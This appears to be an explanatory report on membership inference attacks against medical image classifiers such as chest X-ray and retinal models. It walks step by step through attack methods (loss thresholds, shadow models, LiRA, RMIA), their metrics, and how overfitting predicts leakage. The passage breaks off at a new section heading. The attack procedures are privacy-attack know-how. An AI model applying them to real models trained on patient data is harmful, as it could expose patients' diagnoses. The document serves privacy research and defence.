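# Membership inference attacks on medical image classifiers: overfitting, class balance and patient privacy

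## What is a membership inference attack, and what can it reveal about a patient?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. In medical imaging, the record is an image, such as a chest X-ray, retinal photograph, close-up of a skin lesion or mammogram, and the model is a classifier that recognises disease in it. The idea comes from genetics. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that someone who has a person's genotype can tell whether that person's DNA is in a pooled sample, even when it makes up less than 0.1% of the pool. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to classifiers. Its attack on a model of hospital stays in Texas was right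 more than 70% of the time.

A membership inference attack yields only a yes-or-no answer about whether a record the attacker can already describe was in the training data. Reconstruction attacks try to recover the content of the training data, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists membership inference as a possible building block for them.

### The classifier and its training data

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chest X-ray that the model assigns a 78% chance of pneumonia. Some classifiers choose among diagnoses that exclude one another, so the probabilities add up to one. Chest X-ray models more often score a dozen or so conditions separately, because a patient can have several at once. In this report, the model's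 confidence usually means the probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis.

Developers train a classifier on images whose diagnoses they already know. The training procedure runs a small batch of images through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct diagnosis, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis. A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a confidence of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69.

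Developers hold back some images as test data and check the model's accuracy on them to see whether it has learned anything of general use. A model overfits when it fits its training data better than unseen data from the same source, and the generalization gap is its accuracy on the training data minus its accuracy on the unseen data. Some gap is normal, even with the standard precautions against overfitting. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took those precautions when training a classifier of everyday objects. It reached 92% on unseen images with a gap of 8 percentage points, so it got practically every training image right. The same-source condition matters in medicine because a drop in accuracy when a hospital in another city adopts the model may come largely from differences in scanners and patients, and only partly from overfitting.

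Overfitting can also be defined as the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on the training data, as in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017). A model can have a gap in loss without a gap in accuracy. For example, it may classify a training image and an unseen image correctly but be more confident about the training image. An attacker who can see the model's confidence can use that difference as evidence of which image was in the training data.

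### The attack as a game

Researchers usually describe the attack as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. The version below follows Carlini and colleagues, who adapted it from earlier work by Yeom and colleagues, among others.

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of images and trains the target model, the model under attack, on it.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads the challenger picks an image at random from the training set (a member), and on tails a fresh image from the same population (a non-member).
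3. The attacker receives this image and its correct diagnosis, but not the result of the toss.
4. The attacker may send images to the target model and read the output, and may also collect other images from the same population.
5. The attacker guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess is right.

Because both branches of step 2 draw on the same population, the image alone does not help the attacker guess which branch it came from. Yeom and colleagues prove that, in their version of the game, heads and tails are equally likely whatever the image shows until the attacker consults the model, so any success beyond chance must come from the model. Results are harder to interpret when members and non-members come from different populations. In one experiment, Knolle and colleagues took members from one American hospital's X-rays and non-members from another's. They point out that the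 results are not directly comparable with those of a standard test, although a real attacker would probably face such a mixture. The next section explains how the attacker turns the model's output into a guess; in brief, models tend to be a little more confident about images they have trained on.

Step 3 makes the large assumption that the attacker already has the image. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) includes this assumption in its definition, in which the attacker holds the exact input and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A successful attack on an X-ray classifier therefore links an image the attacker already has to a dataset, but does not reveal X-rays the attacker has not seen.

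The requirement is somewhat looser in practice. Patients often contribute several images, and an attacker who identifies one of them as training data learns that the patient was in the training set. Knolle and colleagues also tried attacks with incomplete records, and for some emergency-department patients, age, sex, complaints and vital signs were enough for the attack to work. That experiment used health records and electrocardiograms, not images.

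### When the answer harms someone

How useful the link is to an attacker depends on who is in the training set. If the images come from a large hospital's general archive, the attacker learns that the patient once had an X-ray there, which someone holding the X-ray may well have known already. Even this disclosure can be unwelcome. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* that membership can disclose the institution or place where a person received care.

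Membership reveals a patient's diagnosis when everyone in the training set has the same disease. Knolle and colleagues cite a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an attacker who has someone's blood test results and infers that they were in the training set learns that the person had cancer, even if the results alone don't show it. The same could happen with an unremarkable retinal photograph in a training set that came entirely from a multiple sclerosis clinic. Membership adds much less when the image itself shows the disease, as with an obvious tumour on a mammogram.

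Most diagnostic classifiers fall between these cases, since a model has to train on both pneumonia and healthy lungs to distinguish them. Membership alone then doesn't reveal which group a person belonged to, but it can still greatly change the probability that they have the disease. If half of the people in the training set have a disease that affects one person in a hundred, an attacker who learns that a patient is in the set, and knows nothing else about them, can raise the estimated probability that the patient has the disease from 1% to 50%.

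Researchers disagree about how much membership matters by itself. Carlini and colleagues consider it a privacy violation to reliably identify even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset, however many others the attack misses. Tonekaboni and colleagues hold that detecting membership does not on its own indicate a privacy risk, especially when the training data contain no names. They would ask whether the information that triggered the detection singles out one individual. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns only datasets in which membership is sensitive. It is hard to see how a reliable attack on a single-disease cohort could be harmless, but Tonekaboni and colleagues' view seems right for a general archive.

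The same argument arose in genetics. After 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put pooled results from genetic studies behind access controls, for fear that someone would use them to identify participants. Ten years later, it reopened them for most studies. Green (2018) explains in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the agency knew of no case of anyone matching a person to a study in this way, except in research meant to show that it could happen. That record is only partly reassuring, because a successful attacker has little reason to report the attack, and experience with pooled statistics may not apply to neural networks. The NIH also kept stronger protection available for studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatizing traits, a distinction much like the one between a general archive and a disease cohort.

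The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if nobody designed it to disclose that data. Regulators should decide case by case, according to what someone could obtain from the model by means "reasonably likely to be used". The opinion mentions membership inference among the known vulnerabilities. A hospital that releases a classifier therefore cannot assume that privacy law no longer applies just because the model file contains no images.

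### Measuring an attack

Suppose a tester plays the game with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The attack scores each image, and the tester chooses a threshold above which an image counts as a "member". The table shows invented results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate (TPR) | False positive rate (FPR) | Accuracy | Membership advantage |
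|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Strict | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 51% | 0.019 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers. At the lenient threshold, the attack correctly flags 600 members and correctly leaves 600 non-members unflagged, so it is right 1,200 times out of 2,000, or 60%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. With equal numbers of members and non-members, advantage is twice the accuracy, minus one.

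Both figures depend on the threshold, unlike the attack AUC, which is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC also equals the area under the curve of the true positive rate plotted against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Joining the two invented points to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.60. *De-identification is not enough* reports an AUC of 0.79 and an advantage of 0.47 for an attack on a model trained on de-identified clinical notes to assign diagnosis codes. That advantage corresponds to about 73% accuracy on a test split evenly between members and non-members.

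Of the 21 people the strict threshold flags as members, 20 really are, though that proportion would fall if members were rarer than in this test. The threshold still scores poorly on most of these measures, because its accuracy is barely better than chance and it misses 98% of the members. This is why Carlini and colleagues want testers to report the TPR at low FPR, meaning the share of members an attack finds when it may wrongly flag very few non-members, say one in a thousand.

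"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two imaginary attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everybody else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Their accuracy is identical, but only the first endangers anyone. Accuracy can also mislead for real attacks. A simple attack that flags images with a low loss as members reached 60% accuracy against the paper's classifier of everyday objects, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

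The measure is hard to estimate reliably in medicine, where datasets are often small. With 1,000 non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to one image wrongly classified as a member.

All of these figures average over many people. Knolle and colleagues also compute an attack AUC for each record by training 200 models, half with the record and half without. The AUC for that record is the probability that a model trained on it returns a higher confidence than a model trained without it. The average AUC can be near 0.5 even when the AUC for some individuals is near 1, so it matters which of the two a study reports.

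### Class imbalance, and two meanings of "balance"

Medical image collections seldom contain equal numbers of each diagnosis. In EMBED, a large American collection of mammograms, most images show healthy breasts. Suppose a collection has 9,000 normal chest X-rays and 1,000 that show pneumonia. The class ratio, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, is 9, and a useless model that always returns "normal" would be 90% accurate. Developers commonly address this imbalance with undersampling or class weighting. Undersampling discards images from the larger class before training, usually at random. Here it would remove 8,000 normal X-rays, leaving 1,000 of each kind. Class weighting keeps every image but counts errors on the smaller class more heavily, in this case nine times as much.

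Class balance in the training data is separate from the balance between members and non-members in a test of an attack. By "balanced attack accuracy", Carlini and colleagues mean accuracy when the coin in step 2 is fair, so that members and non-members are equally likely. An attack on a model trained on nine normal X-rays for every pneumonia X-ray can be tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, or on a set in which one image in a hundred is a member.

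A careless tester can still confuse the two. Suppose a tester undersamples as above, trains on the remaining 2,000 X-rays, and uses the discarded ones as non-members. Every non-member is then normal, while half of the members have pneumonia. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the diagnosis is pneumonia will identify half of the members with no false positives, achieving a membership advantage of 0.5 without using the model.

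## How does an attacker tell a training image from an unseen one?

In each of the attacks below, the attacker computes a score from the target model's output for an image and guesses that the image is a "member" of the training set if the score is high enough. The simplest attacks need only one output from the target model. The strongest also need other models, usually trained by the attacker, to estimate what the target model would output for the same image if it had never trained on it.

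### Guessing from the diagnosis alone

The simplest attack works even when the model returns a diagnosis without probabilities. The attacker submits the image and guesses "member" if the model gets the diagnosis right. Yeom and colleagues analysed this attack, and *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (Li, Li and Ribeiro, 2021) uses it as the baseline for judging other attacks.

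If an attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly, the true positive rate is the model's accuracy on training images and the false positive rate is its accuracy on unseen ones. The membership advantage is the difference between these rates, so it equals the generalization gap. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier of everyday objects with a gap of 8 percentage points. Against that classifier, the attack would have an advantage of 0.08, or 54% accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

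A test that labels every correctly classified image as a training image would wrongly flag the 92% of unseen images that the model classifies correctly. The attacker cannot make this test stricter, because a diagnosis is either right or wrong and there is no threshold to adjust.

### Setting a threshold on the loss

An attacker who sees the model's probabilities can distinguish a high-confidence correct answer from a low-confidence one. The attacker computes the loss from the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. One version uses the average loss on the training images as the threshold. As Li and colleagues note, developers don't normally publish this average, so the attacker has to estimate it by training a similar model on similar data.

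This attack can fail because an image's loss depends on how easy the image is to classify, as well as on whether the model trained on it. Suppose that any competent model gives a typical normal chest X-ray a confidence of 0.99, whether or not it trained on that X-ray. An unusual case of pneumonia might get 0.70 from a model that trained on it and 0.20 from one that did not. If the target model trained on the pneumonia X-ray but not the normal one, a strict loss threshold wrongly flags the normal X-ray, which has a loss of 0.01, and misses the pneumonia X-ray, which has a loss of 0.36.

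Carlini and colleagues found this pattern in their classifier. Guessing "member" for the 1% of images with the lowest loss was right only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while guessing "non-member" for the 1% with the highest loss was right every time. The attack can therefore show that some images were probably not in the training data, but it cannot reliably identify any that were. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis does not remove the problem, because images with the same diagnosis also vary in difficulty.

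### Shadow models and a second classifier

Shokri and colleagues replaced the hand-set threshold with a rule learned from examples. The attacker doesn't know which images the target model trained on, but can train imitations, called shadow models, whose training data the attacker does know. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects images that resemble the target model's training data and draws several training sets from them.
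2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each set, preferably with the same architecture and training procedure as the target model.
3. The attacker runs each shadow model on the images it trained on and on an equal number it did not, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a second classifier to predict these labels from the outputs. Each diagnosis gets its own classifier, because typical outputs differ between diagnoses.
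5. The attacker submits the patient's image to the target model and passes the output to the second classifier for that diagnosis.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the target model works. If a commercial service trained it, the attacker can pay the same service to train the shadow models. Shokri and colleagues did this with Google's service, using retail purchase records, and their attack had a median accuracy of 94%. They trained between 10 and 100 shadow models, depending on the dataset.

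They also showed that an attacker without suitable data can sometimes generate it. They start with a random record and keep changing it until the target model classifies it with high confidence. Shadow models trained on such records gave 90% accuracy on the purchase data. But they warn that the search may fail when the inputs are high-resolution images, so an attacker would probably need real X-rays to imitate an X-ray classifier.

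These results came from models that overfit badly. The two largest image classifiers were right on only 60% and 20% of unseen images. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on their better-trained classifier, the method's accuracy was 59.6%, against 59.4% for the loss threshold, and it found 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The method's second classifier uses more of the output than a loss threshold does, but it still applies one rule to every image with the same diagnosis, so it can't adjust for an X-ray that is easy to classify.

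### Correcting for easy images

Shadow models can supply that information if the attacker runs them on the image in question. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) used them to set a separate threshold for each image. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler correction, which takes the target model's score for an image and subtracts the average score from models that were not trained on it.

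With minus the loss as the score, the normal X-ray in the example above gets ln 0.99 − ln 0.99 = 0, and the pneumonia X-ray gets ln 0.70 − ln 0.20, or about 1.25. The two images are now ranked correctly. Good positioning or a typical appearance raises every model's confidence, so its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference reflects the effect of having trained on the image, plus random variation between training runs.

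Watson and colleagues usually trained just one reference model (also called a shadow model). The correction raised the attack AUC of the loss score in eight of their nine tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.73, although the attack's accuracy fell from 71% to 66%. The improvement came among the highest scores, which an attacker would use to keep false accusations low. Carlini and colleagues, also using CIFAR-10, found that the corrected attack identified 1.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the plain loss threshold identified none.

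Subtracting an average ignores how much the confidence usually varies. A difference of 1.25 is strong evidence if every model that has not seen the X-ray gives it a confidence close to 0.20, but it could easily be due to chance if those confidences range from 0.05 to 0.80.

### LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, accounts for this variation. It chooses between two hypotheses, that the target model trained on the image and that it did not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what the attacker observed under the first hypothesis, divided by its probability under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, setting a threshold on this ratio finds at least as many members as any other test with the same false positive rate.

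Ideally, the observation would be the whole trained model, but nobody can calculate the probability that training produces a particular neural network. LiRA therefore uses only the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis and assumes that this confidence, once transformed, follows a bell curve under each hypothesis.

The transformation is necessary because confidences lie between 0 and 1 and tend to bunch up at the ends, whereas a bell curve extends without limit in both directions. The logit transform stretches the ends out:

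logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.20, 0.99 becomes 4.60 and 0.999 becomes 6.91. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 barely changes the loss, but on this scale it is about as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.9. Carlini and colleagues found that the transformed confidences were close to bell-shaped, while the raw confidences and the losses were not.

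The full attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, arranged so that half of the models train on the patient's image and half do not.
2. The attacker runs all of them on the image and converts their confidences to logits.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the logits from models that trained on the image and another to the logits from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
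4. The attacker runs the target model on the image, converts its confidence to a logit, and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. The attacker guesses "member" if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the logits for a chest X-ray average 4 among models that trained on it and 2 among models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. These means correspond to confidences of about 0.98 and 0.88. The target model returns a confidence of 0.98, which has a logit of 3.89. That is 0.11 below the member mean, where the normal curve for members has a height of 0.397. It is 1.89 above the non-member mean, where the normal curve for non-members has a height of 0.067. The likelihood ratio is 0.397 / 0.067, or about 6.

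An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50% would now put it at about 86%, while one who started at 1% would put it at only about 6%.

A ratio of 6 is also too weak for an attacker who wants very few false positives. About 3% of models that never trained on this X-ray would reach a logit of 3.89. To reduce that to 0.1%, the attacker would have to raise the threshold to a logit of 5.09 (a confidence of 0.994), which only about 14% of the models that did train on the X-ray would reach.

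The same two curves give the attack AUC for a single record, the measure Knolle and colleagues used to compare patients. They divide the difference between the means by the square root of the sum of the two variances, then look up the result in the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, the result is 2 / √2 = 1.41, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92.

Now take an easy X-ray with a member mean of 6 and a non-member mean of 5.9, again with standard deviations of 1. If the target model returns a confidence of 0.9975, the logit is 6 and the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. The model is more confident than it was about the first X-ray, but the attacker learns almost nothing, because models that never trained on the image are almost as confident.

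The table shows how the attacks performed when Carlini and colleagues ran them on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 256 shadow models for each attack that uses them.

| Attack | Members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shadow models and a second classifier | 0.3% | 59.6% |
| Loss minus the shadow models' average | 1.3% | 59.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 63.8% |

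Much of LiRA's lead comes from the bell curves, but some comes from querying the target model with several versions of the image. Developers often train on shifted and mirrored copies of each picture, so the model may have been trained on those too. With a single query per image, LiRA found 5.6% of members. Adding the mirror image raised this to 7.5%, and using 18 versions gave the full 8.4%.

LiRA's main drawback is the time needed to train its shadow models. Each CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take roughly a day, and models for full-size medical images can take far longer. The attacker can use the same shadow models for many patients if each patient's image is in half of the training sets, but must have all of those images before training starts.

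An offline version avoids this restriction. The attacker trains all the shadow models in advance, without the patient's image, and fits only the non-member curve. The score depends on how rarely a non-member would get a confidence as high as the one observed, which is about 3% of the time for the first X-ray above. Carlini and colleagues report that this version found 7.1% of members, not far below the full attack. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) reports much weaker results from running the published code, so the offline figure is less reliable than the others.

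LiRA's performance also drops quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, because a few values give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Pooling the estimate across images helps, but this assumes that confidence varies by the same amount for every image.

### RMIA, which needs only one or two reference models

The robust membership inference attack (RMIA) of Zarifzadeh and colleagues compensates for a shortage of reference models by using other images. The attacker measures how much more confident the target model is about the patient's image than models usually are, then checks whether that excess is unusual compared with the excess for other people's images.

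1. The attacker divides the target model's confidence in the patient's image by the average confidence that similar models have in it.
2. The attacker calculates the same ratio for many comparison images from the same population.
3. The patient's image "beats" a comparison image if its ratio is larger. The attacker can also require it to be larger by some factor.
4. The score is the share of comparison images that the patient's image beats, and the attacker guesses "member" if the share exceeds a threshold.

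The average in step 1 should cover both models that trained on the image and models that did not. In the offline version, which needs less computation, the attacker has only models that did not, and scales their average up to account for the missing models that did. For example, if one reference model gives the patient's X-ray a confidence of 0.88, the attacker might adjust this to 0.93. If the target model returns 0.98, the ratio is 0.98 / 0.93, or 1.05. A comparison X-ray with a target confidence of 0.95 and an adjusted average of 0.96 has a lower ratio, 0.99. If the patient's X-ray has a higher ratio than 480 out of 500 comparison X-rays, its score is 0.96. With no extra factor in step 3, a threshold of 0.96 should wrongly flag about 4% of non-members.

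RMIA makes two corrections. It divides by the reference models' confidence, which corrects for easy images just as the subtraction described earlier does. It then uses the comparison images to check whether the target model is unusually confident in general, perhaps because its developers trained it for longer than the reference models. RMIA needs only a few reference models because it doesn't require a standard deviation for each image.

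On CIFAR-10, with a single reference model, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an attack AUC of 0.69 for RMIA and 0.53 for offline LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA found 1.2% of members and LiRA 0.5%. Comparison images require much less computation than reference models, but the attack needs many of them. In a test with 254 reference models, the AUC was 0.65 with 250 comparison images and 0.68 with 2,500, and hardly improved beyond that.

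RMIA's advantage over LiRA largely disappears when the attacker can train hundreds of shadow models. With 254 models, both attacks had an AUC of 0.72 on CIFAR-10, though Zarifzadeh and colleagues still found more members with RMIA at very low false positive rates. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), however, cite evidence in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that LiRA finds substantially more members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested models first trained on a large general dataset and then adapted to a new task, a common approach in medical imaging. RMIA was less sensitive to the number of shadow models in these tests but did not outperform LiRA.

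*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results by showing that the two attacks are special cases of one family, differing in how many quantities the attacker estimates separately for each image. Estimating more quantities helps when there are enough shadow models to make the estimates reliable, but otherwise adds noise. The choice of attack should therefore depend on how many shadow models are available, which would favour RMIA for most attackers on medical classifiers.

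The newest variant, described in *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), combines LiRA and RMIA. The paper points out that RMIA counts whether the patient's image scores higher than each comparison image, but not by how much. Unlike LiRA, RMIA also doesn't use the fact that models trained on an image tend to vary less in their confidence about it. The new attack calculates LiRA's ratio for the patient's image and for the comparison images, and keeps the size of each difference. The paper reports that it finds over 25% more members than strong earlier attacks when false positives must be very rare.

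### Chest X-rays with several findings

LiRA and RMIA take one confidence score per image, the probability of the correct class, but most chest X-ray models score each condition separately. Knolle and colleagues reduce these scores to a single number.

A classifier that can report several findings in one image calculates a raw output for each finding and converts it separately into a probability between 0 and 1. The logit transform reverses that conversion, so an attacker who sees only the probabilities can recover the raw outputs. The attacker then applies the softmax function to them, which classifiers with mutually exclusive diagnoses use to make their probabilities add up to one, and sums the resulting values for the findings that are actually present.

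Suppose a patient has pneumonia and fluid around the lungs but no fracture, and the model gives these three findings probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10. Applying the logit and then the softmax is the same as converting each probability to odds and dividing by the total. The odds are 9, 4 and 0.11, which add up to 13.11. The two findings that are present have combined odds of 13, so the combined confidence is 13 / 13.11, or 0.992. The attacker takes the logit of this number and proceeds as usual. The method also applies to normal X-rays, because the labels in the two large chest X-ray collections that Knolle and colleagues used include "no finding".

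The combined number measures only how strongly the model favours the findings that are present over those that are absent, so doubling all three odds would not change it. A more natural extension of LiRA would fit a bell curve with one dimension for each finding present. Knolle and colleagues tried this and found it worked less well, probably because a curve with more dimensions takes more shadow models to estimate.

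### What access to the model's parameters adds

All of these attacks are "black-box", meaning that the attacker only submits images and reads the output. Someone who has downloaded the model file can also mount a "white-box" attack, which uses the model's parameters. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that, under certain assumptions about how training distributes the parameters, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so the parameters would add nothing. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the best attack does need the parameters when a model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch procedure that developers normally use for neural networks.

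The measured gains from white-box attacks have been modest and inconsistent. Watson and colleagues tested a score based on how much an image would change the model's parameters if training continued. After correction for difficulty, this score had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.73 for the loss. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, its AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the loss. Jebreel and colleagues describe the gains from white-box attacks in earlier work as marginal.

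An attacker who has the target model's parameters can also avoid training a reference model from scratch. Watson and colleagues continued training the target model on other images until it partly "forgot" the original ones, then used the result as the reference. On CIFAR-10, this gave an AUC of 0.71 with the loss score, slightly below the 0.73 from a separately trained reference model.

Knolle and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their study because they consider parameter access unrealistic when a developer deploys a model carefully. That reasoning does not apply to open-source models, including the two chest X-ray classifiers they attacked, because anyone can download their parameters.

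## How far does overfitting explain the attack's success?

Every attack in the previous section relies on a model responding differently to an image after training on it. Overfitting is this difference averaged over many images, so models that overfit more should leak more. Yeom and colleagues expressed this relationship as a formula, which lets us calculate how much of a published attack's success comes from the generalization gap alone.

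### The accuracy that a gap guarantees

As the previous section showed, guessing "member" whenever the model gets the diagnosis right gives a membership advantage equal to the generalization gap. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is therefore

1/2 + (a − b) / 2

where *a* is the model's accuracy on its training images and *b* its accuracy on unseen ones. A gap of 10 percentage points gives 55%. The result is exact if the tester measures the attack and the model's accuracy on the same images. Anyone who has the patient's image and diagnosis can run this attack, so the formula gives a minimum for what the best attack can achieve, but no maximum.

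A similar result holds for the loss if it cannot exceed some limit B. The attacker computes the loss for the image and guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B. The membership advantage is then the average loss on unseen images minus the average loss on training images, divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, B is 1 and the advantage is again the generalization gap.

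The logarithmic loss that developers normally use grows without limit as the confidence in the correct class approaches zero, but the attacker can cap it at a value B. Suppose B is 4.6, the loss at a confidence of 0.01, and the capped loss averages 0.05 on training images and 0.51 on unseen ones. If the attacker guesses that an image is unseen with probability loss/B, the advantage is (0.51 − 0.05) / 4.6 = 0.10, or 55% accuracy. Guessing this way is equivalent to drawing a threshold at random between 0 and B, so at least one fixed threshold must do as well or better.

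### A test on retinal photographs

In *White-Box Membership Attack Against Machine Learning Based Retinopathy Classification*, Hamidouche, Bellafqira and colleagues (2022) attacked models that grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. Their 3,262 retinal photographs were graded normal, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. They used 1,500 to train the target model, 462 to test it and 1,300 for a shadow model.

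The attack follows Shokri and colleagues' method, with one shadow model and a second classifier. The attacker in this study also has the target model's parameters, so the shadow model starts as a copy of the target and continues training on the attacker's own photographs. The attack itself then uses only the probabilities that the target model returns.

Hamidouche and colleagues tried two standard network designs. ResNet18 graded 73.62% of its training images and 72.36% of the test images correctly, and the attack reached 51.42%. EfficientNet scored 96.64% and 76.81%, and the attack reached 60.03%. The formula predicts 50.6% and 59.9% from the gaps between training and test accuracy alone. The shadow model and second classifier therefore added less than one percentage point to what an attacker could achieve by checking whether the grade was right. That excess could be chance, because with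 462 test images the standard error of the test accuracy is about 2 points, more than ResNet18's entire gap.

This comparison assumes that the attack results are accuracies on equal numbers of members and non-members, but the study is unclear on both points. Hamidouche and colleagues say they measure precision, the share of images flagged as members that are members, but then call the results accuracy. They had 1,500 members and 462 non-members. If they tested the attack on all 1,962 images, always guessing "member" would score 76% on either measure, well above the attack's reported score. They treat 50% as the level of random guessing, so they probably used equal numbers.

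The choice of measure affects the conclusion. With equal numbers of members and non-members, guessing "member" for every correctly graded image has a precision of 50.4% against ResNet18 and 55.7% against EfficientNet. If 60.03% is a precision, the attack on EfficientNet beat this simple guess by about 4 points. Precision also depends on the ratio of members to non-members. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) report that the precision of one of their attacks fell from 87% to 21% when they changed the test set from five members per non-member to five non-members per member.

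Hamidouche and colleagues found that the attack on EfficientNet reached 66% accuracy for grades 1 and 4, which they attribute to differences in the size and composition of each grade's training data. Against ResNet18, the results for individual grades matched the overall figure. The formula also applies within a grade, where an attack accuracy of 66% corresponds to a 32-point gap between the classifier's accuracy on training images and on unseen ones. If EfficientNet classified about 97% of the training images in those grades correctly, it would have to classify only about 65% of the unseen ones correctly. That is plausible for a grade that is hard to diagnose, but the study doesn't report EfficientNet's accuracy by grade, so this can't be checked.

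### Other image classifiers

Two models are too few to establish a pattern. Rezaei and Liu attacked nine more, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, its 100-category counterpart CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. They made the attacker's task easy by revealing the true membership of up to 80% of the images, then tested the attack on the rest. The table compares their results and those from the retinal photographs with the formula's predictions.

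| Images and model | Generalization gap (points) | Attack accuracy predicted from the gap | Reported attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ResNet18 | 1.3 | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| Retina, EfficientNet | 19.8 | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.7 | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 14.6 | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 5.5 | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 4.5 | 52.3% | 56.1% |
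| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 48.6 | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 21.7 | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 17.2 | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 7.9 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| ImageNet, Xception | 7.1 | 53.5% | 51.2% |

For seven of the eleven models, the attack came within 1.5 points of the prediction. On ImageNet it did worse than the simple attack of checking whether the model was right, so a trained attack can miss even the evidence that the gap guarantees. The attack exceeded the prediction most on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, but that figure is doubtful. Rezaei and Liu also ran the simple attack, and for the three CIFAR-100 models its reported accuracy is 4 to 13 points away from what the models' accuracies imply, which is possible only if the two were measured on different images.

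*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) also finds that the accuracy of most attacks rises with the generalization gap.

However, the gap between training and test accuracy does not fully determine the risk, because attacks that use the model's confidence can also exploit images that the model would classify correctly with or without training on them. Against Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, LiRA's accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher than the gap predicts.

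Two models with similar accuracy gaps can also leak very different amounts of membership information. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct answer. The gap was 12.1 points without it and 13.5 with it, but the membership advantage rose from 0.22 to 0.37. Khalil and colleagues suggest that label smoothing leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's outputs for its training images. Such a pattern has little effect on the accuracy gap.

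### How a small gap can hide memorized patients

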